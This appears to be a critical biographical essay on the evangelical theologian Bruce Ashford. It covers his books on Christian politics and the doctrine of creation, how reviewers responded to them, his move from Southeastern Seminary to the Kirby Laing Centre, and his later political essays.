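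In *Letters to an American Christian*, Ashford takes a traditional conservative position on guns. He writes that Jesus's saying about turning the other cheek "doesn't apply broadly to self-defense scenarios in a fallen world." The Gospel Coalition's reviewer, who agreed with Ashford about almost everything, objected that he offers virtually no evidence for this from theology or the Bible. Christians who think Jesus forbade violence will want that evidence. Even if Ashford is correct, a right to self-defense does not settle whether the state should require background checks or ban certain rifles.

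Steve Bishop, who also follows Kuyper, disagreed with Ashford on guns and on what he called a "slight reservation about global warming." In *Review of Bruce Ashford's Letters to an American Christian* (2018), he praised the opening letters as an excellent introduction, but doubted that even Kuyper would have accepted all of Ashford's positions. Bishop shares Ashford's theology and still rejects some of his policies, which is good evidence that the policies do not simply follow from the theology. According to Reading Acts, Ashford concludes that conservatism serves his aims better than liberalism does. That judgment may be reasonable, but it depends on views about markets, law and American history that many Christians do not hold.

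Reviewers generally liked his tone. In *A Conservative Christian Alternative to Panic Politics* (Christianity Today, 2018), Bryan McGraw, a political scientist at Wheaton College, found the letters amiable and fairly generous. He credited Kuyper for some of this tone. He suggested that people who distinguish church, state and economic life can hold firm political views and still accept that their fellow citizens differ, while people who don't are tempted to treat every election as an apocalypse.

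But McGraw thought Ashford was too gentle with his own side. Ashford criticizes white ethnonationalism and says minorities still struggle unfairly, but McGraw wanted him to add that conservative Christians had helped create the problem, especially in the South. He also could not find President Trump's name in the book, although Ashford's advice about civility often reads as criticism of Trump's politics. McGraw suspected that naming the president would have lost Ashford many of the readers he wanted to reach. That is a practical reason to leave the name out, but the omission lets readers approve of civility in general without applying it to the politician they support.

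The silence also makes the final letter, on Christians' political marginalization, less convincing. Ashford expects most Americans to find Christian beliefs about sex and gender implausible or even hateful. McGraw agrees that conservative Christians feel besieged, but he points out that they had a president who openly protected their interests. They were losing cultural arguments but keeping much of their political power, so they needed advice on using power as well as living without it.

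Both Reading Acts and The Gospel Coalition found the treatment of the issues in *Letters to an American Christian* thin. The Gospel Coalition's reviewer blamed the letter format, which gives readers Ashford's answers without making them sort through rival claims. The student's liberal professor and conservative Uncle John could have represented opposing views, but Reading Acts considered them caricatures who make Ashford's middle path look better. The length seems to be more of a problem than the format. Each letter runs about nine pages, which would leave little room to answer a serious opponent on same-sex marriage or gun control even in an essay.

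### *The Gospel of Our King*

In April 2019 Baker Academic published *The Gospel of Our King: Bible, Worldview, and the Mission of Every Christian*, which Ashford wrote with Heath Thomas, a professor of Old Testament at Oklahoma Baptist University and a former colleague at Southeastern. They begin by asking what people are for, and answer that "the world exists, you and I exist, for the King" (quoted in *Book Reviews*, *Journal for Baptist Theology & Ministry*, 2021).

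The first four chapters tell the biblical story with God as king throughout. God makes the world and appoints human beings, who bear his image, to care for it under him. They rebel, and God then makes a series of covenants, or binding promises, with his people. Publishers Weekly's review, *The Gospel of Our King* (2019), counts six in the Old Testament, all leading to Jesus, in whom the authors see "all the major symbols and stories of the Old Testament" realized. The gospel is the news that this king has died and risen to save his people, and at the end of the story he restores the earth.

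Ethics and Culture's *The Gospel of Our King* outlines a middle chapter that defines worldview, gospel and mission, and four final chapters on the theological, social, cultural and global sides of Christian mission. Ashford and Thomas derive this broad mission from God's kingship. They argue that because people have rebelled against God in every part of life, obedience in any part shows support for "God's claim to the throne." By this reasoning, an honest accountant and a missionary both support that claim. Ashford and Thomas warn that Christians who skip creation and new creation, the beginning and end of the story, will have an incomplete idea of their mission. If the story covered only sin and forgiveness, it would be harder to see how work such as accounting relates to it.

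Some Christians worry that if everything is mission, nothing is. The Gospel Coalition's reviewer of *The Gospel of Our King* anticipates this objection and replies that the God of the Bible is relational, so a broad social mission reflects his character. That gives Christians a reason to visit a sick friend, but it doesn't help a church choose between spending its last $10,000 on a missionary or a food bank. Ashford and Thomas offer some help by insisting that proclaiming the gospel must always remain "the center of mission."

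Two readers on Goodreads object that this makes their view "prioritistic" instead of holistic, meaning that it ranks evangelism above works of mercy. The readers have a point about the label, but a mission can include many kinds of work and still put one first. The ranking may make the broader definition acceptable to Southern Baptists.

One of these readers also questions the authors' claim that sin "doesn't have the power to destroy creation's order." This is the distinction between structure and direction from *Every Square Inch*, and the reader asks how it can account for earthquakes, plagues and famines. A corrupt bank is a good thing that people have misused, but earthquakes don't come from people misusing the earth's crust. If earthquakes belong to the created order, God's good world was dangerous from the start, and if they came with the fall, sin damaged the structure. The distinction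 is more useful for human institutions, where Ashford mostly applies it.

Even there, the story settles fewer political questions than Ashford and Thomas need it to. If Christ is king over everything, Christians owe him obedience as voters and legislators, but that doesn't mean they know what he wants done about tariffs or the minimum wage. Nor does it mean that their political work is part of the church's mission, and VanDrunen would deny that it is. To answer him, Ashford and Thomas need the further claim that Christ is already redeeming politics and will bring something of it into the restored world.

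They also say that mission in a secular age calls for "persuasion rather than coercion." As advice on how to speak to neighbors, this fits the story well, since the king will complete his own victory and does not need Christians to force it. But laws coerce people. If Christians persuade a legislature to ban abortion, the state will enforce the ban on citizens who were not persuaded. Ashford could defend such a law as protection for the unborn, as he does in the Rieff essay. He must then show that the law is just, and its supporters' civility is not enough to show that.

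## From Southeastern to the Kirby Laing Centre, 2019 onwards

Ashford took a sabbatical in 2019, the year *The Gospel of Our King* came out, and Keith Whitfield, a theologian on the faculty, served as acting provost. On July 6, 2020, Southeastern's faculty and staff learned by email that Ashford had resigned as provost and was "returning fulltime to the classroom" as professor of theology and culture, the Biblical Recorder reported. Whitfield became acting provost again. Two weeks later, Akin said he would nominate Whitfield for the permanent post, subject to the trustees' approval in October, according to the Biblical Recorder. Whitfield held the post until June 2023, when Scott Pace succeeded him, according to Southeastern Seminary's *Whitfield Returns to Full-Time Teaching; Pace Elected New Provost* (2023).

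In his CV, Ashford dates the end of his professorship to October 2020 and describes himself afterward as an independent writer and speaker in Raleigh. The Biblical Recorder reported no reason for his resignation as provost, and Ashford gives none in the CV for leaving the faculty.

Outdated online biographies obscure this sequence. IVP Academic and Baker Academic, which each published one of his books, still call him provost. The Center for Hebraic Thought's *Dr. Bruce Ashford* does too, and it also places him at "SBTS," the usual abbreviation for a different Southern Baptist seminary, in Louisville, Kentucky.

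### The centre in Cambridge

According to his CV, Ashford joined the Kirby Laing Institute for Christian Ethics (KLICE) in Cambridge, as the Kirby Laing Centre was then called, in 2018, while he was still provost. The Centre's *About KLC* traces it to 2006, when an institute in Oxford reorganized, took a new name and moved to Tyndale House, a center for biblical research in Cambridge. The name honors Sir Kirby Laing, an evangelical businessman from a family of builders, whose foundation supports the work.

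KLICE was legally part of Tyndale House until 2020. Early in the pandemic it had to become an independent charity, and late that year it became the Kirby Laing Centre for Public Theology (KLC). Ashford left Southeastern at about the same time, but he had already been a fellow of the centre for two years, and he went on working from North Carolina.

The KLC is a registered charity with its own trustees. The "Cambridge" in its full name refers to the city, and the centre claims no legal tie to the University of Cambridge. Its director, the South African theologian Craig Bartholomew, supervises doctoral students through Trinity College, Bristol, for the University of Aberdeen.

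Fellows do research in their own fields, and the Kirby Laing Centre encourages them to publish at the highest academic level and to make their work accessible to churches. One outlet for this is its magazine, *The Big Picture*, which appears three times a year. The centre's listed fellows include a physicist at Baylor University, a composer, a former education minister of Zimbabwe, and Steve Bishop, who had criticized Ashford's views on guns and global warming. Most of them have jobs elsewhere, so a fellowship seems to be an affiliation with a network of scholars and not a salaried post. By 2024 the centre listed Ashford as a Senior Research Fellow.

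### *The Doctrine of Creation*

The main product of this connection is *The Doctrine of Creation: A Constructive Kuyperian Approach*, which Ashford wrote with Bartholomew. The 448-page book came out on November 10, 2020, and won a Christianity Today Book Award, according to IVP Academic's *The Doctrine of Creation*. Bartholomew described the book's origins to Quinn, a Southeastern professor and his former doctoral student, in an interview titled *The Doctrine of Creation* (Quinn, 2020). Some scholars who met in Canada had noticed that theologians were writing many books on theology and another subject, such as science, but few that developed a central doctrine at length from the Bible. Bartholomew proposed a series that would do this in Kuyper's tradition. He and Ashford wrote the first volume, and the publisher would decide on others after seeing how it did.

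Ashford and Bartholomew think Christians have neglected creation partly because of what they call gnosticism, the recurring idea that matter is inferior to spirit and that salvation means escaping from it. Bartholomew told Quinn that evangelicals also tend to hurry to the cross and the resurrection, and that modern societies encourage the neglect by treating religion as private. Bob on Books' *The Doctrine of Creation* (2021) adds that arguments about when the world began have overshadowed everything else the doctrine implies. Ashford and Bartholomew also see a cause outside the church, which they call "de-creation," borrowing Rieff's term. A reviewer for the Henry Center, an evangelical theological institute, says they blame Nietzsche, Joyce, Picasso and Derrida, among others, for an age that ignores or rejects God's design.

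The ancient and medieval part of this history is weak. *The Doctrine of Creation*, a review in Reformed Journal, discusses two of the theologians whom Ashford and Bartholomew accuse of undervaluing the material world. They write that Origen, a third-century scholar, expected a "disembodied existence in God," but Origen affirmed the resurrection of the body. They also charge Thomas Aquinas with putting Aristotle's philosophy where Christ should be, relying on a modern critic instead of Aquinas's own text. The reviewer argues that they have not shown where Aquinas went wrong, without claiming that he was right about everything. If the criticism holds, Ashford and Bartholomew may have dated the neglect of creation too early and underestimated how much of the doctrine Catholics preserved.

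Their positive case rests on seven propositions, which the Henry Center's reviewer lists. The creator is the triune God, and his creation is good, varied and coherently ordered. He intended human beings to develop it. Since the fall, people have twisted it toward wrong ends, but sin cannot corrupt its structure. God will finally restore creation and raise it above its original condition.

The new book draws from these the view of culture that Ashford had set out in *Every Square Inch*. It adds mostly exegesis, including long readings of Genesis 1–3 and the last two chapters of Revelation. As examples, the chapter on culture discusses the rise of modern science, the painter Makoto Fujimura and the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, and the last chapter considers how belief in creation should affect what people eat.

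Bartholomew told Quinn that because God will renew this creation rather than another, Christians' service in every area of life is "of eternal significance." The Gospel Coalition's reviewer of *One Nation Under God* had asked for an account of what carries over into the world to come. Bartholomew provides only part of one, since he admits that it is not always easy to say what will continue.

The Henry Center's reviewer thinks the book says too little about Christ. Ashford and Bartholomew worry that theologians such as Karl Barth, whom they otherwise admire, make creation a mere preliminary to redemption. The reviewer replies that Christ, as both God and a human creature, already is the union with God for which the world was made, so he both repairs creation and embodies its purpose.

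Ashford has a practical reason to resist this. If government and farming have a meaning of their own as created things, a Christian can discuss them with an atheist before they agree about Jesus. Yet he and Bartholomew also write that "there is no neutral ground in the creation" and that people need the gospel to see what is around them. Taken strictly, this would leave little room for the "thin" arguments Ashford recommended in 2015. Their answer is presumably common grace. It explains why a Christian and an atheist can agree that fraud is wrong, but it helps little when they disagree about marriage and each thinks the other is failing to see what marriage is.

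The sharpest disagreement concerns evolution. Bartholomew says he and Ashford deliberately left science out because Christians need a sound doctrine of creation before they can discuss science well. *Review of The Doctrine of Creation* (2021), in the journal of a Baptist seminary in Detroit, praises the book's exegesis and says the book has no competitors, but objects to this decision. The reviewer points out that Ashford and Bartholomew twice quote Bavinck's description of death as "an alien intruder" in God's world without explaining how animals could have died before humans sinned.

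This is a problem within their own argument as well as a disagreement with biologists, and it resembles the problem earthquakes posed for *The Gospel of Our King*. Either predation belonged to the good creation, in which case animal death was not an intruder, or sin changed how lions are built and so damaged creation's structure. Ashford and Bartholomew could say that Bavinck meant only human death. Many Christians take that view, and explaining it would have taken only a paragraph.

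### Columns and political work

Ashford had written opinion pieces since well before he left Southeastern. His CV lists a series for Fox News during the 2016 election. In March he asked whether conservative evangelicals should consider a third-party candidate instead of Donald Trump, and in May he asked what they should do now that Trump was about to become the Republican nominee. After the election he offered them a "blueprint," and on Inauguration Day he wrote about what every Christian owed the new president. McGraw had noticed that *Letters to an American Christian* doesn't name Trump, but Ashford clearly had no general rule against naming him.

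Ashford was a conservative who usually sided with Republicans but sometimes tried to change their minds. In early 2017 he backed several of Trump's nominees, including Betsy DeVos for education secretary and Neil Gorsuch for the Supreme Court. The same winter he urged support for the BRIDGE Act, a bill to protect from deportation immigrants who had arrived illegally as children, and published a piece called "God is Not a White Supremacist."

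By 2020 his main outlet was *First Things*, to which he had first contributed in 2013. He made the case for Amy Coney Barrett within days of Ruth Bader Ginsburg's death that September, and the next day discussed whether the Southern Baptist Convention should change its name. Much of his other writing there is about books, including lists of seven Catholic theologians for Protestants to read and seven Protestants for Catholics. In an appreciation of Pope John Paul II, Ashford recalls reading George Weigel's biography of the pope in Russia at Christmas 1999, so his reading in Kazan went beyond Kuyper, Schaeffer and Lewis. His review of *Last Best Hope*, the journalist George Packer's 2021 book on America's divisions, is titled "Sacred Order in Social Order," which echoes the name of Rieff's last series of books.

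Ashford also works as a speechwriter and political consultant. Neither his CV nor his KLC profile names a client, so readers can't tell from them how partisan the work is. The work is consistent with his principles, since he objects to churches acting as political parties, not to Christians working for politicians. But a consultant depends on politicians for income, which could make it harder for Ashford to follow his own advice to hold party loyalties loosely.

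He has also held unpaid or advisory roles. His ERLC fellowship ended in 2020, the year he became a trustee of the Institute on Religion and Democracy, a conservative Christian group in Washington. He had been advising Prison Fellowship, a ministry to prisoners, on theology since 2018. LifeWay, the Southern Baptist publisher, published his *How to Survive an Election Season* in 2020, and in 2021 he contributed a chapter to a Routledge handbook on church and state. The chapter's title repeats his earlier claim that church and state should be separate, but not religion and politics.

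### Against the "humanitarian religion"

Ashford has also written on politics for the KLC. "Doing Politics as a Preview of Christ's Kingdom" (Kirby Laing Centre, 2022) has a title that echoes the comparison with a movie trailer. He argues more combatively in "Resisting the Political Idol of Our Progressive Age," an essay in *The Big Picture* (Kirby Laing Centre, 2024).

He argues there that the West's dominant faith is a "humanitarian religion," an imitation of Christianity with God removed. Its followers believe that peace and unity are humanity's natural condition, that nations and religions cause evil by dividing people, and that abolishing strong forms of both will bring a new age. Ashford traces this religion to Auguste Comte, a nineteenth-century French philosopher who wanted love of Humanity to replace love of God and designed feasts and a calendar to that end. Ashford takes his analysis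 from Aurel Kolnai, a Hungarian philosopher who predicted in the 1940s that Christian views on marriage, sexuality and abortion would come to seem unintelligible or even reprehensible.

Kolnai's prediction was good, but that does not show he was right about the cause. Contraception and women's employment also changed how people thought about marriage, and few of those people had read Comte. Ashford says that most Europeans have begun to accept Comte's vision. He names six writers who share his interpretation but cites no evidence of what Europeans think. Many Europeans rarely go to church, but they cheer for their national team and would not say they want religion or their country abolished.

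His reply to the humanitarian creed begins with where evil comes from. He accepts that institutions can be corrupt, and says the Bible itself exposes such corruption. But he argues that no change of institutions will end evil, because it also comes from the human heart. This argument is the best part of the essay, and it gives people a reason to distrust anyone who promises that one reform will cure a society.

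He then argues that God answered sin by restoring creation rather than starting again, so Christians should prefer reform to revolution. He draws on Groen van Prinsterer, a Dutch historian who influenced Kuyper and blamed the violence of the French Revolution on unbelief. The preference is sensible, given how many revolutions have ended in bloodshed, but it is harder to apply as a principle. Abolitionists destroyed slavery rather than reforming it. Ashford would surely say they were right because slavery was never part of God's design, but a socialist can say the same of capitalism. Ashford would have to show that private ownership belongs to creation in a way that slavery did not, and he does not attempt this here.

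Finally, he defends nations and strong religion. Nations, he writes, stand between the individual and the mass of humanity, and some of their distinct cultures will survive into the new earth. That is more definite than anything Bartholomew told Quinn. In defense of strong religion, he repeats his warning from *Letters to an American Christian* that political ideologies become idols. He includes nationalism and conservatism among these ideologies, but gives each only a clause and spends most of the essay on progressivism.

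Ashford warns that societies will deteriorate if their people are governed only by "anemic" bodies such as the European Union or by a global community such as the United Nations. Bartholomew, in his introduction to the same issue, calls the United Nations and the international courts "crucial instruments of international law and order" and wants them strengthened. The two positions are compatible, since a country can keep its own government and still answer to a court. But Ashford worries about a world without nations, while Bartholomew, writing about Gaza and Ukraine, worries about nations that nobody can restrain. A belief that evil comes from the human heart supports Bartholomew's worry at least as well as Ashford's, because it also applies to the people who govern nations.
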